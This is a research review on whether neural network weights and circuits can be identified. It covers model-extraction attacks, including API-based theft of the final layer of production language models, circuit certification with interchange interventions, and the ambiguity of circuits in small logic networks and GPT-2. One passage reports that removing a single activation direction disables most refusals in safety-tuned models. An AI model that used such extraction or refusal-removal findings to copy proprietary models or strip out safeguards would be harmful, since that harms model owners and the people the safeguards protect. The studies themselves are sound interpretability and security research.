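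Researchers have kept these errors manageable in published attacks by choosing favourable targets. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks in its own study. The published successes therefore don't carry over to most networks in use.

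Coarse rounding can even make different weights indistinguishable in principle. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs in 16-bit arithmetic and the running total is exactly 1. Adding either 0.0004 or 0.0001 leaves the total at 1, so the two weights behind these contributions have the same effect. Qaiss and colleagues encountered this problem while simulating an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption, which depends on the intermediate sums inside the network. This attacker gets more information than any query provides, and the simulation added no measurement noise, but the attacker often still could not recover the exact weights. A working approximate copy needed orders of magnitude fewer measurements.

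### High agreement with the wrong signs

If a good copy is much easier to obtain than the true weights, agreement between the copy and the original can't be strong evidence that someone has recovered the weights. An October 2026 study by Biswas and colleagues shows how much agreement and weight recovery can differ. They extracted as many weight directions as they could, then completed the network by training on the original's labels.

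The experiments compared ReLU with leaky ReLU, which lets through 1% of a negative input. All the networks had four hidden layers. Six were trained on synthetic clusters of points, and two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each range in the table covers eight repetitions, but the CIFAR-10 results come from one run per network.

| Hidden neurons and data | Recovered, ReLU | Recovered, leaky ReLU | Deepest layer, ReLU | Deepest layer, leaky ReLU |
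|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, synthetic | 20–23 | 21–25 | 4–5 of 8 | 2–5 of 8 |
| 56, synthetic | 29–31 | 31–34 | 0 of 8 | 0–1 of 8 |
| 256, synthetic | 131–141 | 221–229 | 0 of 64 | 51–57 of 64 |
| 832, photographs | 499 | 807 | 0 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

A plausible reason for the sharp difference in the larger networks is that an inactive leaky neuron still passes on 1% of its input, so its outgoing weights still have a small effect on the output. Three inactive neurons in a row pass on only a millionth of the signal, so the weights may be identifiable in principle but lost to rounding in practice. Among the three synthetic ReLU networks, one had no third-layer neurons that stayed inactive across more than 200,000 test inputs, one had a single such neuron, and one had two. Extraction recovered neurons in the deepest layer only for the network that had none.

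But the comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation. For ReLU, the program accepted a weight direction only if the data clearly singled it out. For leaky ReLU, Biswas and colleagues relaxed this rule and kept candidates that were close enough to the true weights, which a real attacker wouldn't know. On the smallest networks, ReLU did better than leaky ReLU in the deepest layer.

The program used other privileged information: the network's gradients, its hidden activity and, when extracting later layers, the true weights of earlier ones. When the researchers withdrew only the program's access to the gap between the top scores, the number of neurons it recovered in the 256-neuron ReLU network fell from 142 to 24.

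Yet the completed copy of that network agreed with the original on every test input, even in a run that had recovered only 139 of the 256 directions and none in the deepest layer. The copy of the leaky network for photographs agreed with its original only 58% of the time, although 97% of the directions had been recovered. Recovering the directions doesn't recover the complete weights, and only about half the signs in this copy were right, which is no better than guessing.

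The signs also provide the clearest evidence against inferring structure from agreement. In 24 runs on synthetic data, Biswas and colleagues inferred the signs without access to the true weights. Only 46% of the signs they decided were correct, but the finished copies agreed with the originals on an average of 99.7% of inputs.

Part of the explanation is that a wrong sign need not change the label. Let $z$ be the total input to a neuron, and let $L$ bound how strongly a change in the neuron's output can affect the scores. If a copy is correct except for one reversed neuron, the label stays the same whenever the winning class leads by more than

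$$2(1 + \alpha)\,L\,|z|,$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope for negative inputs. Training the output layer can compensate for much larger errors. In one run on the 256-neuron ReLU network, agreement was 14% before the researchers fitted the output layer to the original's labels and 100% afterwards, with the hidden neurons unchanged.

The synthetic task also makes agreement easy. The original networks classified at least 99.9% of the points correctly, so any other network that learned to separate the clusters would agree with them on almost all the points, whatever its weights.

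### Copying without extracting

Someone who only wants a copy can skip the extraction and train a new network on the original's answers, a method called distillation. In Biswas and colleagues' comparison, distilled copies agreed with four of the six synthetic originals on all test inputs and with the other two on 96% and 99%. On photographs, the distilled copies reached 50% and 53%, compared with 56% and 58% for the copies built from extracted directions. The extracted directions may have helped with the harder task, but the extraction had the advantage of the privileged access.

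Distillation does not justify any claim about the original network's weights, because many sets of weights produce the same labels. Biswas and colleagues recorded a structure score of zero for the distilled copies, but they warn that this was a bookkeeping convention. They did not compare the copies' weights with the originals', so some neurons might match by chance.

The perfect scores establish little, as tests on harder inputs show. When the researchers drew random inputs from a wider region than the training data, the copies built from extracted directions agreed with the original synthetic networks on only 22% to 61% of those inputs. The distilled copies agreed on 33% to 53%.

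### The last layer of a commercial language model

Extraction from a large commercial model has succeeded for one layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If $h$ is the internal state and $W$ is the weight matrix of this layer, the scores are

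$$\ell = Wh.$$

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but $h$ has far fewer entries. So the score vectors for different prompts all lie in a space with only as many dimensions as $h$. The numerical rank of a large collection of these vectors gives that number, which is a fact about the model's architecture. Prasse and Van Mieghem's rank calculation for epidemics uses the same algebra, but in their case a low rank prevented recovery of the graph.

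Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20, and found that the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions respectively. They also determined the number of dimensions for gpt-3.5-turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000.

The recovery is exact only up to an invertible matrix $G$, because

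$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h).$$

For ada, $G$ contains about a million arbitrary numbers. The attack therefore finds the space of possible score vectors, but it doesn't show which internal coordinates the model uses or recover the earlier layers.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make such attacks harder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently used the same low-dimensional structure in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had an embedding size of about 4,096.

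## Networks with equal accuracy and different circuits

Weight extraction works only if a change in the weights alters the outputs. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two systems whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities, though only one has feedback loops. They also derived how many internal measurements a researcher needs to settle a claim about how a network works, and tested the result on trained networks.

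### Two systems with the same outputs

Both systems have four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit computes the parity of the other three, switching on if an odd number of them are on. The four units do this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the feed-forward chain, unit 1 takes a random state at each step, and each later unit correctly copies the one before it with a probability of 0.697.

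The experimenter sets the starting state of unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. If we write "off" as 1 and "on" as −1, computing a parity becomes multiplication. After one step, unit 2 of the recurrent network is in state $z_2 s_1 s_3 s_4$, where $s_i$ is the starting state of unit $i$ and $z_2$ is −1 if unit 2 makes an error and 1 otherwise. Units 3 and 4 follow the same rule. After two steps, unit 1 is therefore in state

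$$z_1\,(z_2 s_1 s_3 s_4)(z_3 s_1 s_2 s_4)(z_4 s_1 s_2 s_3) = z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4\, s_1,$$

because $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ each appear twice and cancel. The output is just the input with four chances of being reversed. A unit that is right with probability $p$ has an average $z$ of $2p - 1$, so the four together average $0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 = 0.155$, and the output matches the input with probability $(1 + 0.155)/2 = 0.578$. In the chain there are two chances of reversal, with an average of 0.394 each, and $0.394^2$ is also 0.155.

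No number of such trials can distinguish the two systems, but they differ in integrated information, which is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Integrated information measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way.

The networks match only at a delay of two steps, and comparable readings after one or three steps would differ. But He and colleagues prove that, for any single delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it at that delay.

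Recording unit 2 after one step distinguishes the two networks, even with a sensor that misreads 10% of the time. In the chain, the reading matches the starting state of unit 1 in 65.8% of trials. In the recurrent network, it matches in 74% of trials if units 3 and 4 start in the same state, and in 26% if they start in different states. If the experimenter uses all starting states equally often, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network.

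### The information distance

The figure of 17 comes from a standard measure of evidence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over trials, of the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is under the true system than under a rival. For an outcome with probability $p$ under the true system and $q$ under the rival, it is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

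If the recurrent network is the true system, a trial in which units 3 and 4 start alike gives $\mathrm{kl}(0.74, 0.658) = 0.016$, and one in which they start differently gives $\mathrm{kl}(0.26, 0.658) = 0.33$. The average is 0.17. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, or about 17 trials. Always starting units 3 and 4 in different states would reduce this to about nine.

A claim about a mechanism usually has far more than one rival. The information distance is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available actions in the best way:

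$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the true mechanism, and $\theta'$ ranges over all mechanisms that would make the claim false. An action $a$ is a choice of what to set and what to record, $w_a$ is the share of trials that use it, and $P^a$ is the resulting distribution of outcomes.

He and colleagues call a stopping rule a certificate if it asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the mechanism and however long the experiment runs. They prove that a certificate sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

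$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is zero, a certificate asserts the true claim with probability at most $\alpha$, no more often than it may assert a false one, and more trials do not help. This is the case for the claim that the recurrent network has positive integrated information when the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs two steps apart. In the terms used earlier, a distance of zero is a failure of structural identifiability for the claim in question, and a small positive distance is a practical one.

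Establishing one claim about a mechanism can take much less data than estimating the whole mechanism. He and colleagues wanted to show that the integrated information of one four-unit network exceeded 1.004 bits. Estimating all 64 of the network's transition probabilities closely enough to show this took 7.5 million observed transitions, or about 260,000 if they assumed the wiring was known. Testing the claim directly took 53,000 under the same assumption.

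### Thirty recurrent networks and six language models

The claims about trained networks concern the size of a circuit. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find the units that carry the answer, the researchers used an interchange intervention. They ran the network separately on two different beginnings of a sequence, copied the activity of a chosen set of hidden units from one run, the donor, into the other, and then ran the network on the rest of the sequence. The intervention succeeded if the output was correct for the donor's beginning. They tried all 64 sets of units on all 512 combinations of sequences, so the success rates are exact. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks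 and four units in 1 network.

They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, and in five models of the same architecture that others had trained from different random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom threw a ball to", where the answer is Anna. The donor prompt repeats Anna's name instead of Tom's, so its answer is Tom. A swap replaces the chosen heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on the donor prompt, and it succeeds if the model then gives Tom a higher probability than Anna.

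All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass the 90% threshold, and each of the other five needed two. The researchers first tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. They then tested each of the 144 heads individually and in every pair, so the search could not have missed a smaller circuit.

The five retrained models have different pairs of heads, but some of this variation is only apparent, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Four of the pairs have one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and the fifth has one in layer 8 and one in layer 9. GPT-2 small's three heads are in layers 7 and 8, but it was also trained with a different recipe.

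These models provide a numerical example of the bound. For the claim that some small set of heads succeeds with a probability above $\tau$, the information distance is $\mathrm{kl}(\mu, \tau)$, where $\mu$ is the success rate of the best such set. In one of the retrained models, the best pair succeeds on 96.3% of prompts. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum average number of interventions is

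$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mathrm{kl}(0.963,\ 0.9)} = \frac{3.00}{0.0283} \approx 106.$$

GPT-2 small's best three heads succeed only 90.53% of the time, so the distance falls to 0.00016 and the minimum number of interventions rises to about 19,000. In simulated tests, the certificates needed a median of 93,916 interventions in this case and 528 in the previous one, each about five times the minimum. Near the threshold, halving the gap between $\mu$ and $\tau$ quadruples the number of interventions needed to establish the claim.

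### Ten training runs

The language model Pythia-160m allows a cleaner comparison because its ten released training runs differ only in random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The table shows results for the same task with names at the end of training, again with a threshold of 90%.

| Training run | Accuracy | Heads in the smallest set found | Success rate of the best single head |
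|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 1 | 99.4% |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 1 | 97.8% |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 2 | 88.9% |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 2 | 86.5% |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 2 | 67.3% |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 2 | 61.4% |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 3 | 75.4% |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 3 | 27.7% |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 3 | 23.6% |
| Original | 97.0% | 5 | 28.9% |

The sizes one, two and three are exact. In the original run no pair is enough, but the search might have missed a set of three or four that is.

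The threshold exaggerates some of the differences. With a threshold of 85%, seeds 9 and 1 would need only one head each. But the last column does not depend on a threshold, and it ranges from 24% to 99% among models with similar accuracy. Nobody could predict from the accuracy of seeds 2 and 5 that a single head can switch the answer in only one of them.

The circuit also changes within a single run. Between step 20,000 and the end of the original run at step 143,000, accuracy on the task stayed between 94% and 100%. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set found changed size twelve times. A circuit that a researcher finds at one checkpoint may therefore be out of date at the next, even if accuracy stays high.

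*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports similar variation for another task. Its method for finding important heads selected a different small set in each of six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model. In one run, all four selected heads were in the first layer, and in another, all four were in late layers. Switching off the four late heads in the second of these runs lowered the model's score from 0.53 to 0.27. But switching off the four first-layer heads selected in the other run lowered the same model's score to 0.25. So the method did not select everything that mattered, perhaps because later layers depend on the first one for their input.

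*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) concludes that researchers should not treat a circuit as the definitive account of a phenomenon unless it recurs across several random initialisations. This is sensible for claims about what models of a certain kind learn. But the circuits in models trained from other initialisations matter much less for a claim about one particular model, such as a safety claim about a product.

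### Why 100 prompts are often too few

Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. He et al. simulated this for false claims about the six language models, where the true rate was on the wrong side of the threshold by half a percentage point. The estimates supported these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

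Sampling error accounts for most of this. A set of heads that succeeds on 89.5% of all prompts will succeed on more than 90 of 100 randomly chosen prompts about 39% of the time.

The 38% applies to claims that are only just false. Across all 855 false claims in the Pythia runs, estimates from 100 prompts supported 12%, but they again supported 38% of those false by at most two points. Certificates supported the false claims in 0.1% of simulated audits. The search's own estimates used 256 prompt pairs but were less reliable than estimates from a fresh sample of 100 prompts. They supported 151 of the 855 false claims (18%), because the search had selected sets of heads that happened to do well on those pairs.

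### Audits of larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each: the task with names, recalling capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they proceeded as follows:

1. They measured the effect of swapping each head alone on 256 prompt pairs and kept the 32 heads with the largest effects.
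2. They built up sets from these heads one head at a time, keeping the six most successful sets at each size.
3. They estimated the success rates of the best sets on 4,000 further pairs.
4. They registered claims of the form "at most $k$ heads suffice", with up to six candidate sets for each claim and a predicted cost.
5. They tested each claim on newly drawn prompt pairs until the certificate was complete or the budget ran out.

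For the largest model, they used smaller numbers in the first three steps.

They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. The three failures were all in the smallest model at a 98% threshold, where the best sets succeeded on 98.0% to 98.1% of prompts.

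The researchers registered a claim only if a set had already beaten the threshold in the pilot by at least 0.2 percentage points, so the high success rate doesn't mean that claims about circuits are usually true. The audits do show that a pilot can predict quite accurately how much evidence a claim will need. The live tests took about 335,000 interventions in total, compared with eight million for the searches and pilots.

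The certificates are valid even if the search was poor, because they used only prompts drawn after a set had been proposed. A poor search could only miss smaller circuits. To show that no smaller circuit exists, the researchers had to rule out every smaller set in the model. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. They established the exact size of the smallest circuit in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the smaller model and the larger model each need exactly three.

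### The same function with different hidden activity

Head counts describe a network's internals only coarsely. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out in full how much hidden activity can vary between networks that compute the same function, in the simpler case of two layers of weights and no activation function. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and its hidden activity is $W_1 x$. As with the matrices in an attention head, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two layers leaves the function unchanged.

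Suppose a network has to reproduce its input, and there are two items, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two of the possible solutions are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\ W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},\ W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -10 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the solution on the left, the hidden activity for the two items is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the items look unrelated. On the right it is (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so they look almost the same. A researcher who compared the hidden activity would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that give identical outputs for every input.

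Braun and colleagues prove that achieving the lowest possible error on a second, unseen dataset leaves a network's hidden activity almost unconstrained. To illustrate this, they chose weights for which the hidden activity traced the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. Robustness to input noise doesn't constrain the hidden activity much either, because the noise passes through the product $W_2 W_1$, which is the same for both solutions above.

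Noise in the weights does distinguish the two solutions. If every weight varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average squared error is about 0.0004 for the solution on the left. It is about 0.02, 50 times as much, for the one on the right, because the large weights in its $W_2$ amplify the errors of the first layer. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to this kind of noise all have the same pattern of similarities between items, and that the task and the data determine this pattern. The hidden units can still differ, because rotating the hidden activity leaves the similarities unchanged.

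If training favours small or robust weights, similar hidden activity in two networks may therefore reflect a shared task, but someone who knows only the outputs cannot check whether it does. The mathematical result applies to linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. They added idle neurons, or rescaled or duplicated existing ones, without changing the function. The altered networks were as accurate as the originals on test images but lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

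### What intervention buys and what it assumes

Recording more units is sometimes enough to identify a mechanism, as with the parity network and the chain. In other cases only an intervention helps. He and colleagues analysed parity networks with five units, two of them hidden from the experimenter. Let a hidden unit's fidelity be $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that it computes its parity correctly. Recordings of the other three units, however long, depend only on the product of the two fidelities, so fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64. Setting one of the hidden units once is enough to make the recordings differ, though only by a percentage point or two.

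Accurately predicting the results of interventions is also much stronger evidence about a mechanism than accurately predicting ordinary behaviour. In another experiment, He and colleagues set all the units of small random networks to every possible state and recorded what followed. Models fitted to about 260,000 of these transitions predicted almost perfectly, and their integrated information was off by more than 20% in only about 1% of cases. These errors occur because integrated information can jump when the mechanism changes slightly, just as circuit size changes by a whole head when a success rate crosses the threshold.

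To get these benefits, the experimenter must be able to reach the relevant components and set them without disturbing anything else, which is easy in software and very hard in a brain. The experimenter must also choose the right components. If a network spreads a variable over parts of many heads, swapping whole heads will give a poor description of it.

An interchange intervention also combines activity from two prompts, which can put the network in a state it might never reach by itself. The intervention shows what the network would do in that state, which may differ from what it does normally. He and colleagues limit this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ very little.

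The certificates for heads require only that each prompt pair is drawn independently from a fixed set of prompts, so that a set of heads has one fixed success rate. They do not rely on an equation for the network. But the guarantee covers only prompts of the kind tested. The task with names used twelve sentence templates and 149 first names, so a certificate for that task does not guarantee how the same heads perform in ordinary text.

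### From a set of heads to an algorithm

A certified set of heads can switch the network's answer but may be far from enough to produce it. The smallest set in GPT-2 small consists of three heads that, in the published circuit for this task, keep later heads from attending to the repeated name, so that the later heads copy the other name to the output. Swapping the three heads reverses which name is copied, but the network still needs the later heads to do the copying and earlier components to detect which name occurs twice. The interventions left all of these components in place and changed nothing before the last token. Measuring the circuit error of Méloux and colleagues would be a much stricter test, because it requires running the circuit with the rest of the network removed.

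The same limit applies to He and colleagues' audit of a safety mechanism. For each of five models that refuse most harmful requests, they used at most 200 interventions to certify that removing a single direction from the model's internal activity stops more than 90% of refusals. This establishes that refusal depends on something along that direction, but does not explain how the model recognises a harmful request.

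A certificate that one set of components is sufficient also doesn't show whether other sets are sufficient. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* points out that language models can contain backup heads that take over only when the main ones fail. Several different circuits in one network can fit its behaviour equally well.

Two models with different head counts may still use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier work in which larger Pythia models needed more components for the task with names even though the steps of the computation were the same. One model may use three heads for a step that another carries out with one. The ten Pythia runs may therefore share an algorithm, but the certificates can't show whether they do.

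Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to describe the algorithm. They alter components that don't affect a model's behaviour on the task, which gives many variants that should still use the same algorithm. If two models share an algorithm, one model's hidden activity should be as similar to that of the other model's variants as it is to that of its own variants.

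They checked the test on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Each algorithm had 100 variants, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task with names, comparisons within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family averaged at least 0.73, while comparisons between the two families averaged 0.13.

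A low score on the test could also mean that the variants covered too few of the ways to carry out one algorithm, because the hidden activity of a network can change almost arbitrarily while its function stays the same. Braun and colleagues proved this for linear networks. In the experiment with lists, the researchers knew the algorithms because they had written them. For GPT-2 and Pythia, they could compare the scores only with circuits that other researchers had proposed.

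## Small logic networks: several circuits that fit equally well

A computer can test every possible circuit in a small enough network. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute simple logical functions. They knew every weight, could run any part of a network on its own and could set any neuron to any value. Even with this access, whenever they found a circuit that explained a network's behaviour perfectly, they also found other perfect explanations.

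Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B).$$

Another is to check for each input whether it alone is 1:

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A).$$

### Two computations in one network

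A single network can do both at once. Take four hidden ReLU neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(0, A+B), \quad h_2 = \max(0, A+B-1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, A-B), \quad h_4 = \max(0, B-A),$$

and let the output be $h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$, where anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| $A$, $B$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
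| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry out the "at least one but not both" formula, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ carry out the other.

The circuit error is the share of inputs on which a circuit's output, with the rest of the network removed, differs from the full network's. Both pairs of neurons have a circuit error of zero, although they have no neuron in common. In total, six of the 15 possible sets of hidden neurons have zero error. Testing on held-out data can't show which of them is right, because the table already contains every possible input.

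Interchange accuracy is a stricter measure. It tests a proposed algorithm with the interchange interventions from the previous section. The researcher assigns each of the algorithm's intermediate values to one or more neurons. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, they copy the assigned neurons' activity from the source run into the base run, and make the same replacement for the corresponding intermediate value in the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

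Suppose a researcher assigns "$A$ or $B$" to $h_1$. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), the swap sets $h_1$ to 0. The algorithm returns 0, but the network still returns 1 because $h_4$ is active. The same happens with the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 0). The algorithm and the network agree on the other 14 of the 16 pairs, so the interchange accuracy is 0.875. If the researcher assigns "$A$ and not $B$" to $h_3$, they agree on 13 of the 16. These scores show that neither formula describes the whole network. If the researcher tested $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the other two neurons removed, the score would be 1.

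### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies researchers use to explain networks. In the circuit-first strategy, which they call "where-then-what", the researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, or "what-then-where", the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate values.

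The circuit-first search ran every possible circuit and kept those with a circuit error of zero. The next step was to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a cut-off above which its activity counts as a 1 and below which it counts as a 0. A set of gate labels is consistent if applying each neuron's gate to the 0s and 1s of its inputs always gives the neuron's own 0 or 1. The algorithm-first search tried every assignment of an algorithm's intermediate values to neurons and kept those with an interchange accuracy of 1.

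Researchers found 85 perfect circuits in one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also tried two algorithms on this network, and both fitted perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different placements.

### Why there are so many

Part of the total comes from ambiguous labels. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a second XOR network. With a cut-off of −0.003, the circuit's first neuron computes "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.321 it computes "neither". Both readings are possible because the neuron has three levels of activity, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The second neuron is ambiguous in the same way, and can be read as computing whichever function the first one doesn't.

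Two gates can also differ only on input combinations that never occur. In the four-neuron network above, $h_2$ ("$A$ and $B$") is never true when $h_1$ ("$A$ or $B$") is false, so a researcher who looks only at $h_1$ and $h_2$ could describe the output as either "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" or "exactly one of $h_1$ and $h_2$". An intervention fixes this shortage of excitation. Setting $h_1$ to 0 and $h_2$ to 1 gives an output of −2, which counts as 0, so "$h_1$ and not $h_2$" is the right description.

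The algorithm-first counts also include some duplicates. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and four of them fitted the second network perfectly, in 12 placements. But these four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair describe the same computation with the labels reversed. In one pair, for example, one formula treats a neuron as computing "both" and the other treats the same neuron as computing "not both". Merging the duplicates leaves two algorithms in six placements. Both algorithms check for "at least one but not both", and the longer one repeats part of the check.

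The remaining ambiguity is mostly about location. Two neurons in the first layer both carry "$A$ or $B$", and the algorithm could compute it at either one. The raw counts therefore exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, but removing the duplicates still leaves more than one.

### More neurons, more tasks and noise

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. Widening each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

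Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond that. This is likely because a network with more to compute has fewer spare neurons. Language models have far more neurons than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in them.

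Adding random noise to the inputs during training affected the two searches differently.

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Interpretations in total | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms that fit perfectly | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Placements in total | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Noise almost halved the number of circuits, but each remaining circuit had many more interpretations. The small differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. When the researchers instead made some inputs more common than others, they found more circuits. They also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, so the ambiguity doesn't come from training.

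The one larger network tested distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a final part with three neurons per layer, which is small enough to search. The final part alone had 3,209 perfect circuits. Any valid circuit in the rest of the network could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

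No one can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit after finding a first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 and the name task from the previous section. Their circuits consist of edges, which are connections from one component of the model to a later one. After finding a circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

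Two of the resulting circuits each chose the right name every time, with all other edges set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's total, and shared only 96. Chen and colleagues argue that this redundancy is part of the model's normal operation, not backup heads taking over.

When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. So the second circuit doesn't simply take over when the first is removed. The 96 shared edges might be essential to both circuits, or the rest of the network might interfere.

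Chen and colleagues found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find other good circuits after excluding any one of those edges. This may reflect the test as much as the model. The test measures only which of two names the circuit makes more probable, and a search over more than 30,000 edges might find a combination that favours the correct name in isolation, even if the full model doesn't rely on it.

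### Different edges, same computation

Circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted circuits separately for words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and for a mixture. They ran each extraction three times per model, which gave 75 circuits.

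The edges varied a lot between extractions. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% recurred in all three extractions from the same frequency band. But a circuit extracted from one sample of words was practically as accurate on another sample from the same band. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also raised accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. When the researchers swapped the models' internal activity between rare and common words, the output followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model.

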